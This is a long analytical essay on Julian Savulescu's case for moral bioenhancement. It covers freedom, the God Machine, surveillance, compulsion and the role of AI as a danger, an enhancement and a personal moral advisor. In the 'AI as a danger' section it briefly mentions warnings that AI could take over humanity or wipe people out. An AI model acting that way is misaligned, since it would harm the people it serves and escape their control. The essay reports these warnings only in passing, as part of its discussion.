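Andersson's main objection was that if people are too morally deficient to solve their problems, any institution they create to administer moral enhancement will share the deficiency. Policies written before people are enhanced will be flawed, but enhancing people first would leave a flawed institution to supervise the process. Persson and Savulescu could drop the premise that people are deficient, but then nobody would need enhancing.

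Owen Schaefer, a reader of the post, replied that the same reasoning would rule out moral education, since parents and teachers have moral failings too. He also thought Andersson's premise was too strong. People might judge well nearly all the time but occasionally fail catastrophically, and they could use their normally reliable judgement to guard against those failures. Andersson answered that a racist is not just racist occasionally. He still preferred education, because it carries less risk and a student can always stop listening.

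Schaefer's reply refutes the claim that flawed people cannot improve themselves at all. As another reader pointed out, smokers improve themselves when they buy nicotine patches because they know their willpower will fail. Andersson still has good reason to be cautious about scale. A bad teacher affects one class, but a mistake in a worldwide treatment could affect everybody, including the people responsible for noticing it.

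### Harris and the freedom to do wrong

John Harris's objection would apply even if the people in charge made no mistakes. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* he argued that virtue requires the freedom to do wrong, which participants in the debate call the "freedom to fall", after Milton. People often know what is good and fail to do it, and Harris called the space between knowing and doing "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". He feared that moral enhancement would make wrongdoing impossible, whereas morality should only give people reasons to avoid it.

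Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that enhancement would leave people free on either of two views of freedom. If people can be free even though earlier causes fully determine their choices, enhancement only causes them to do what they believe is right more often, for the same reasons as people who are already good. If freedom requires choices that nothing determines in advance, no treatment can fully control what people do.

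Both halves of this argument are weaker than they look. The first depends on how the treatment works, since hypnosis also causes behaviour and few would call that behaviour free. The second would apply even to a treatment that lowered the chance of a selfish choice from 50% to 1%, because the choice would technically remain open. But someone who values this kind of freedom could fairly complain that little of it was left.

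Savulescu's reply in *To Be Human is to Be Better* is simpler. He said that women are generally more empathetic than men, and nobody thinks they are less free. He also said that nobody would object if men became more empathetic by reading Tolstoy. The comparison with women is a good answer to anyone who thinks being kinder makes a person less free. The Tolstoy example is weaker, because a reader can argue with a novel or put it down. Reading the novel is fairly similar to choosing to take a drug, knowing what it does, but not to being given one by the state through the water supply.

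Savulescu told Winsby that people are free when they set their own rules according to their values. Someone who gets rid of the butter in the fridge has fewer options at dinner but is living as they decided to. By the same reasoning, Ritalin can make a person freer by improving impulse control. He added that a drug that increased empathy and prevented violence would not undermine a person's free will "unless you really wanted to be violent". The fanatics and would-be mass murderers in his extinction argument do want to be violent, so enhancement would restrict their freedom, and he has to show that the restriction is worth it.

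### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson took up that task in a 2012 paper with a thought experiment about the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. If someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) added that the machine is not moral enhancement, since it does not improve anyone's motives.

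They argued that people could still deserve praise for acting well under such a system, and adapted an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in which a device in your brain would force you to choose rightly if you were about to choose wrongly. If you consider the reasons and choose rightly, the device never switches on. You reached your decision exactly as you would have without it, so you deserve the same credit, even though you could not have decided otherwise.

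In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) replied that losing an option can harm people who never try to use it. If the authorities secretly cancel your passport, you lose something even if you stay at home. A seriously ill person who hoards painkillers to be able to choose when to die loses something if the machine replaces the painkillers with sugar pills. Harris is right about these cases, but Persson and Savulescu had already accepted that the loss of freedom is bad, and they hold that the absence of victims outweighs it. In a passage quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, they point out that the law already forbids serious crimes, and the machine only makes them "strictly impossible". Being able to travel is valuable in a way that being able to torture a child is not. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017)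 notes that Harris's side still has to explain why the freedom to fall should matter more than moral behaviour.

Harris also quoted them as "espousing" the God Machine, but the sentence he used was about moral bioenhancement. Shortly before it, they had said that the machine was unlikely to exist in the foreseeable future, if ever.

The question of who would control the machine is harder to answer. In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, which holds that people are unfree if somebody else has unchecked power over them, even if that power is never used. On this view, the God Machine could make people unfree without ever intervening.

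Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could regularly review the machine. But they would permanently ban some acts, such as killing innocent people without their consent, and permanently allow others. If members of the assembly were about to change either list, the machine would stop them, so nobody could correct a mistake in the lists. Making the lists permanent also conflicts with what Savulescu told Mihailov in 2013, when he called following absolute rules that nobody can revise "primitive morality".

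### Ankle bracelets and surveillance

In 2025 Savulescu gave the more practical example of an imagined ankle bracelet that could detect when an adult was about to sexually abuse a child and would immobilise the adult until the police arrived or the child was safe. He thought society should embrace such a device, or at least explore and test it. It would remove only the freedom to abuse children, and he said it should not stop anyone from attending a protest about immigration.

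He acknowledged that real machines make errors, as courts do when they jail or execute innocent people, and that misuse could infringe freedom enormously. The harm would depend heavily on who had to wear the bracelet. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly immobilises each wearer once every 1,000 days. It would immobilise about ten people by mistake each day if 10,000 convicted offenders wore one, which might be acceptable, but 50,000 a day if 50 million adults wore one.

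The interviewer, Phaedra Giannopoulou, asked whether extreme surveillance could achieve the same result without intervening in anyone's brain. Savulescu said he would embrace it if it were perfectly effective and prevented only crimes such as murder and child abuse. He enjoys living in Singapore, where, he said, a huge amount of surveillance keeps crime very low. He added that he is not under surveillance at home and does not feel burdened. He would object to constant monitoring that caught people driving through a red light on an empty road. He thought Singapore had struck a reasonable balance, but that "it could easily swing the wrong way".

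His comfort is weak evidence for that balance. Surveillance most burdens people the authorities might want to stop, such as political dissidents, and a professor who approves of the system is unlikely to be one of them. He also gave no evidence that surveillance, rather than wealth or ordinary policing, explains the low crime rate.

He and Persson also denied in their 2012 book that people have a moral right to privacy. They later argued that an all-knowing God would violate such a right, yet nobody complains that God does so. Lundgren (2025), in *God and the Possibility of a Moral Right to Privacy*, replies that God and a right to privacy do not conflict. In any case, the comparison does little to reassure someone worried about a government, which can make mistakes and act on what it learns.

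### Compulsion and the voluntary alternative

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory". Harris argued in 2016 that they had since retreated, without noticing, from demanding measures strong enough to ensure that nobody caused a catastrophe to speaking mostly of improving people's motivation. He has a point, because better motives only make wrongdoing less likely, and the 2008 paper was about dangers that a single person could cause.

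It is unclear from Savulescu's interviews whether he still favours compulsion. He told TED that the eugenics of the past was wrong because governments forced it on people. In the same interview he called humans "unfit for complete freedom", but he was defending legal limits on which genes parents may choose. He told Mihailov that offering enhancements as an option does not undermine freedom, but earlier in the same answer he praised a case in which people came under pressure.

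Savulescu's example was Cyprus in the 1980s, where he said the inherited blood disorder thalassaemia took up about half the health budget. The church refused to marry couples unless they took a test to see whether they carried it. The church did not tell them to have abortions, but he said everyone then chose prenatal testing and abortion, which greatly reduced the problem. He accepted that the rule took away some freedom but still thought it was a very good decision. However, the rule only made couples get information and left them to decide what to do with it, whereas compulsory moral enhancement would alter the people who make the decisions.

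In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), the bioethicist Rakić and the astronomer Ćirković note that Persson and Savulescu neither advocate nor oppose compulsion in their later writings. Rakić and Ćirković want enhancement to be voluntary. They consider freedom essential to being human, so a state that imposed enhancement to save humanity would itself be doing humanity a kind of existential harm. They would try to give people a longer-term outlook and more respect for one another's liberty, hoping to prevent both extinction and totalitarian rule.

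A voluntary programme would miss the potential attackers Savulescu fears most, since they could decline. Rakić and Ćirković themselves say that stopping someone from making a virus in a basement seems impossible without drastically expanding surveillance.

One reader of Andersson's post described how a voluntary treatment might spread. Schools, banks and police forces would prefer enhanced applicants, so even people who thought they were already good enough would take it to get a job. They would then vote and raise their children with better motives. Another reader doubted that employers would reward the right qualities, since a company may want loyalty more than concern for everyone's interests. The treatment also might not stay voluntary for long, since a teacher who cannot find work without it has about as much choice as a Cypriot couple who had to take the test to have a church wedding.

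## How his emphasis moved from extinction to artificial intelligence

Savulescu never withdrew the argument about extinction, but he used it less after *Unfit for the Future* came out, partly because interviewers and newspapers often preferred to discuss designer babies. In August 2012, soon after the book appeared, the *Daily Telegraph* picked up an article he had written for *Reader's Digest* and reported that an Oxford professor considered it a moral obligation to engineer "ethical" babies.

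The table separates what each later interviewer asked about from the points at which catastrophe and artificial intelligence (AI) came up.

| Interview | Main subjects of the questions | Catastrophe | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED, 2014 | Designer babies, eugenics, a genetically programmed slave | Absent from the edited text | Conscious robots, in passing |
| Nautilus, 2015 | Cloning, designer babies, ageing | Extinction, when asked about the year 2050 | Raised by the interviewer |
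| Winsby, 2018 | Definition of enhancement, inequality, empathy | One remark about psychopaths and biological weapons | As a powerful enhancement |
| Protopapadakis, 2019 | Moral progress, freedom, reproduction, organ donation | A general reference to "the stakes" | Absent |
| *To Be Human is to Be Better*, 2025 | Discrimination, freedom, inequality, AI | No extinction, but a warning of social collapse | Driverless cars and moral advice |

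### What he says when asked why people should be enhanced

David Webber, who interviewed him for TED, began by asking why humanity has an obligation to enhance itself. Savulescu talked about iodised salt and then listed much the same moral limits as in 2010, but this time he did not say that they endangered the species. He did say that "we face an existential crisis where we have to choose", meaning that once science lets people change an outcome, they become responsible for it. TED shortened the conversation, so he may have mentioned the danger to the species in a part that was cut.

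When Winsby asked him for the argument that enhancement is a moral imperative, he said that it improves wellbeing and could make people behave better. His example of bad behaviour was implicit racism. Weapons came up only later, when she asked whether enhancement might reduce human diversity. He said that about 1% of people are psychopaths and warned that "70 million people can make biological weapons" capable of ending the human race. The figure is simply 1% of the world's population, and very few of those people could make such a weapon. In 2010 he had expected this ability to spread within a decade or two, and he gave the same estimate in 2015. By 2018 he was speaking as if it had already spread, without saying what had changed.

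Savulescu still held the survival argument in his Nautilus interview, three years after the book. Steve Paulson spent most of the interview on cloning, genetic selection and long life, then asked about the biggest challenges before 2050. Savulescu answered: "We'll either learn to live with people across the world or we'll face extinction." He named the same two threats as in 2010, small groups with terrible weapons and the failure of large groups to cooperate. He raised the argument when asked about the future, but not when asked about the reasons for enhancement.

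In 2019 Protopapadakis suggested to Savulescu that human rights and respect for autonomy had greatly improved. Savulescu saw only "a veneer of progress", and pointed to factory farming, poverty and American wars. He said that even real progress would not be enough, because technology had become so powerful "for good and evil". But his only example of its misuse was the creation of gene-edited babies in China, which was reckless but did not threaten anyone's survival. The transcript of a public event that November (University of Oxford, 2019) opens with procreative beneficence, his principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best chance of the best life. He told the audience that this principle was common sense.

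His blogging in these years was mostly about gene editing, sport and medical law, but one post listed in *Julian Savulescu's Posts*, written with three colleagues, has the same structure as his argument about climate change. An unvaccinated adult is very unlikely to infect a vulnerable baby with measles, so getting vaccinated may not seem worth the trouble, but if enough people reason this way, the whole group loses its protection. Measles had killed 35 people in Europe the year before, a serious harm but one far smaller than extinction.

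Phaedra Giannopoulou interviewed Savulescu in 2024 for *To Be Human is to Be Better*, which was published in June 2025. She opened with discrimination because it was that year's theme for World Bioethics Day, so Savulescu's own choices are better evidence of his emphasis. He told her that his argument "going back to 2008" was that people could improve their moral dispositions directly as well as through education and institutions, for instance by becoming less racist or readier to make small sacrifices. He did not mention that the 2008 paper was about clever people with weapons of mass destruction. In his last answer he did say that society appeared to be "on the verge of collapse", and blamed relativism, moral limitations and postmodernism. He proposed a "philosophical revolution" and a return to the questions of Plato and Aristotle, which he said society needs with or without bioenhancement.

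Savulescu still traced prejudice to life in groups of about 150 people, as he had in the 2010 lecture, but he now drew a different conclusion from this. His remedy is better suited to discrimination than to terrorism, because a treatment that made most people less prejudiced would do good even if the worst bigots refused it. Discrimination is also a weaker reason for making treatment compulsory. He told Giannopoulou that attractive people unfairly get better jobs and fewer criminal convictions, but few people would accept forced treatment to prevent this.

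### AI as a danger

Savulescu mentioned AI once in the 2010 lecture. According to the University of Oxford transcript, he said that some people predict a "singularity" around the middle of the century, when AI will far exceed human abilities. "Whether or not that's true," he continued, people will certainly have greater powers of self-destruction. He used the prediction to illustrate how fast technology was advancing, and his argument did not depend on it.

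He took AI more seriously in 2013. In *Interview with Julian Săvulescu* he compared science to the runaway train in a novel by Zola, and named "radically increasing artificial intelligence" and the way the internet connects everyone among the biggest problems. Earlier in the interview he had defended what he calls rational evolution, in which people deliberately choose what kind of animal to become. He said that humanity was competing with nature, with the machines it creates and perhaps with life elsewhere in the universe, and that it would be deeply mistaken to leave the outcome to chance. This is the closest he came to offering enhancement as an answer to AI, but he did not say which human abilities would help, and he did not mention moral ones. When the conversation turned to civilisations that destroy themselves, he said he was reflecting "from a very undeveloped perspective" and did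 not study the matter.

Two years later, in an interview for Nautilus, Paulson reminded Savulescu of Nick Bostrom's warning that AI could become sophisticated enough to wipe people out, and asked whether he was talking about something else. Savulescu replied, "I think we are the biggest threat to ourselves," then complained about how internet users censor one another. He did not dispute Bostrom's warning or explain how it related to his own. Earlier in the interview, he had said that technological power grows exponentially while people's capacity to control it does not, but he was answering a question about transhumanists, who hope to merge humans with machines.

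In their 2018 blog post *Ethical AI Kills Too*, Zohny and Savulescu began by observing that it is a challenge to develop AI "that does not eventually take over humanity". They then moved on to how to program moral values into machines.

No known statement of his from 2025 or 2026 proposes moral enhancement as an answer to an AI catastrophe. He and his colleagues in Singapore have published on more practical questions about AI. He co-hosts the Centre for Biomedical Ethics' podcast *CBmE&U*, whose recent episodes cover vaping, feminist science, mental health chatbots, patients' capacity to decide, and legal parenthood. In another episode, *Can AI make better doctors?*, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discusses whether AI could help a doctor decide which patient should get the only available liver.

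### AI as an enhancement

Winsby asked Savulescu about the worry that the rich would buy biological enhancements and leave everyone else behind. He answered that nobody restricts computers or smartphones for that reason, although AI "is going to be hugely more powerful than nearly all biological enhancements". If the objection works against biological enhancements, it should work against AI too, but someone who cares about inequality could accept this and conclude that governments should regulate both. Savulescu partly agreed, since he wanted a safety net that gave people access to technology as well as medicine.

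If he is right about the power of AI, drugs and embryo selection are a fairly small part of the future of enhancement. He did not ask whether the 2008 worry that better thinking makes dangerous people more dangerous also applied to AI.

He did see a danger to personal achievement. He told Winsby that a computer that helps him handle text leaves the work his own, but that there would be a legitimate concern if it "started writing my papers for me". Within five years anyone could get software to do this. Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu (2024) defended the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in *To succeed as an innovation hub, we need ground rules*, an article for Singapore's *Straits Times*. They described a colleague who could still reason well after severe Covid-19 but needed an hour to recover from writing one paragraph. With a model's help, the colleague could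 write again.

They required that a person check the text and vouch for it, contribute substantially to it, and disclose that AI was involved. They reasoned that the way people produce work matters as well as the quality of the result. Savulescu takes a similar view of moral decisions.

### Programming values in advance

In *To Be Human is to Be Better*, Giannopoulou suggested that AI is inherently more reasonable and better informed than people, and asked whether it should make difficult decisions for them. Savulescu began his answer with decisions that people are too slow to make. If a tree falls in front of a driverless car, the car has a fraction of a second to swerve, and swerving might kill a pedestrian. People therefore have to program their values into the car beforehand. He compared this to a Ulysses contract, named after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he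 could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He thought AI might be used in the same way in emergency medicine.

The comparison is only partly right, because Ulysses had only himself tied up, whereas the car's program also determines what happens to a pedestrian who never agreed to it. It is also unclear whether "our values" are those of the owner, the manufacturer or the public.

The 2018 post had discussed these difficulties. A House of Lords committee had proposed that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Zohny and Savulescu objected that a car in an unavoidable collision has to hurt somebody, and that such collisions are certain to happen with millions of these cars on the road. They cited evidence that people want manufacturers to build cars that minimise total harm, but would buy cars that put the passenger first. Selling passenger-first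 cars might therefore save more lives. Suppose passenger-first cars prevent 80% of road deaths and everyone buys one, while harm-minimising cars would prevent 90% but only half of drivers would buy one. The harm-minimising cars would then prevent only about 45% of deaths.

Zohny and Savulescu concluded that the values in a machine must be "settled on and clear cut". Savulescu was less demanding in 2025, when he said that no precise ranking of values exists and that China and America can reasonably weigh freedom against security differently. The two positions are compatible if each country settles the question for itself, but whom a car hits would then depend on where it was bought. A commenter on the post suggested a more achievable standard, that the car should follow rules members of a community could justify to one another, even if philosophers never agree on the right answer.

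Some developers now rely less on fixed rules. The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, quotes Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, in which the company favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". That makes sense for a system that discusses people's problems with them. Savulescu's approach is still reasonable for a self-driving car about to hit someone, because there is no time for discussion.

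### Ethical avatars

Savulescu told Giannopoulou that he and his colleagues had explored "ethical avatars" for slower decisions, such as whether to have brain surgery. An avatar is a language model that is trained on one person's writings, in his case his academic papers, and can also draw on the general knowledge in an ordinary model. He could then talk to "an enhanced version of myself". Other people might prefer to consult a model of Aristotle or Jesus.

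The idea appeared in academic work before ChatGPT. In 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI" that would watch for conditions that impair a person's moral judgement, point out biases and give advice based on the person's own values. In 2018 Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu described an artificial moral advisor modelled on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, has no personal stake and is always consistent. Unlike the traditional ideal observer, theirs would apply principles that the user had chosen. The notes to an early 2025 episode of the podcast Prosthetic Gods list a later paper, co-written by Savulescu, with "Personalized LLMs for Self-Knowledge and Moral Enhancement" in its title. In this work AI is a means of moral enhancement rather than a danger that makes it necessary.

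Peter Singer already has an avatar. The philosopher Matti Häyry interviewed it and then asked whether it might be right to draw a more cautious conclusion from Singer's published work than Singer does. In *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, Singer (2025) replied that he could always say his earlier writings were mistaken and explain why, and noted that the avatar's creator had chosen to make it less confrontational than he is. An avatar may therefore repeat opinions that the real person has given up, in a manner someone else chose. Singer can correct his avatar, but Aristotle couldn't correct a model of himself, and a model of Jesus would have to learn from what other people wrote about him.

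Savulescu's view of moral motivation raises a bigger problem for artificial moral advisors. Protopapadakis asked him about people like Medea, who in Euripides' play knows that what she is about to do is evil and does it anyway. He replied that he wanted research into moral bioenhancement because someone can know what is right without being moved to do it. An artificial advisor mainly supplies knowledge, so it may do little for a person who already believes they should give more to charity but doesn't.

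AI advice can change what people think. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Their judgements moved towards the advice even when they knew a chatbot had written it, yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. This suggests that people may follow a machine while believing that they are thinking for themselves. The study does little to answer the problem of motivation, because judging an imaginary case is much easier than making a sacrifice.

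The advice may also be biased. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas even more strongly than people did. Savulescu counts the underlying belief, that acts matter more than omissions, among the limitations of evolved morality. Newer models may behave differently, but an advisor that learns from people can pick up and even exaggerate the faults he wants it to correct.

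### Machine paternalism and the God Machine

Savulescu told Giannopoulou that AI should improve people's moral deliberation without replacing it. He said people should make their own moral decisions where they can, because they, not a machine, have to take responsibility for their lives. A machine deciding what was best for someone would be "machine paternalism", which he called "deeply dehumanizing".

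In 2014 Savulescu told TED that he had once consulted a psychotherapist about some very difficult personal decisions. He found it largely unhelpful because the therapist explored his desires when he wanted to know what was right. He remembered wishing that a god would look down and tell him, and said he would have obeyed. He called this wish a sign of immaturity. An ethical avatar comes fairly close to fulfilling it, which may be why he insists that people should not simply obey one.

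Earlier in *To Be Human is to Be Better*, however, he had spoken in favor of the God Machine, which does replace people's decisions. In this thought experiment, which he devised with Persson, the machine changes people's minds when they are about to do something terrible. Savulescu said that the sexual abuse of children must be controlled one way or another, and that "if we had a God machine, we should consider employing it". In 2019 he had told Protopapadakis that he never advocated the machine and that it would probably never exist. Those two remarks are compatible, because he could consider using an imaginary device without advocating it. It is harder to reconcile his openness to the God Machine with his view that it is dehumanizing for a machine to decide on someone's behalf.

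Part of the answer is that paternalism means overriding people for their own good, whereas the God Machine protects victims. Savulescu calls himself a follower of John Stuart Mill, who held that society may restrain people to prevent harm to others but not merely for their own good. On that principle, a machine may stop a murder but may not choose a patient's operation.

But his stated reason for rejecting machine paternalism goes further than Mill's principle. He said that to be human rather than an animal is to make your own decisions. If so, the God Machine also takes something human from the would-be murderer whose mind it changes. Savulescu could reply that the victim's life matters more, as he does when people object that the machine reduces freedom. But then he would be weighing the loss of a person's own decisions against other harms, and he would have to explain why preventing a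 terrible harm to that person could never justify the loss. He told Protopapadakis that autonomy is "generally" more important than wellbeing, which leaves room for exceptions.

The ankle bracelet Savulescu imagined for child abusers mostly avoids this problem. It would physically stop the wearer without altering his thinking, so he would still have made his own decision and could be held responsible for it.
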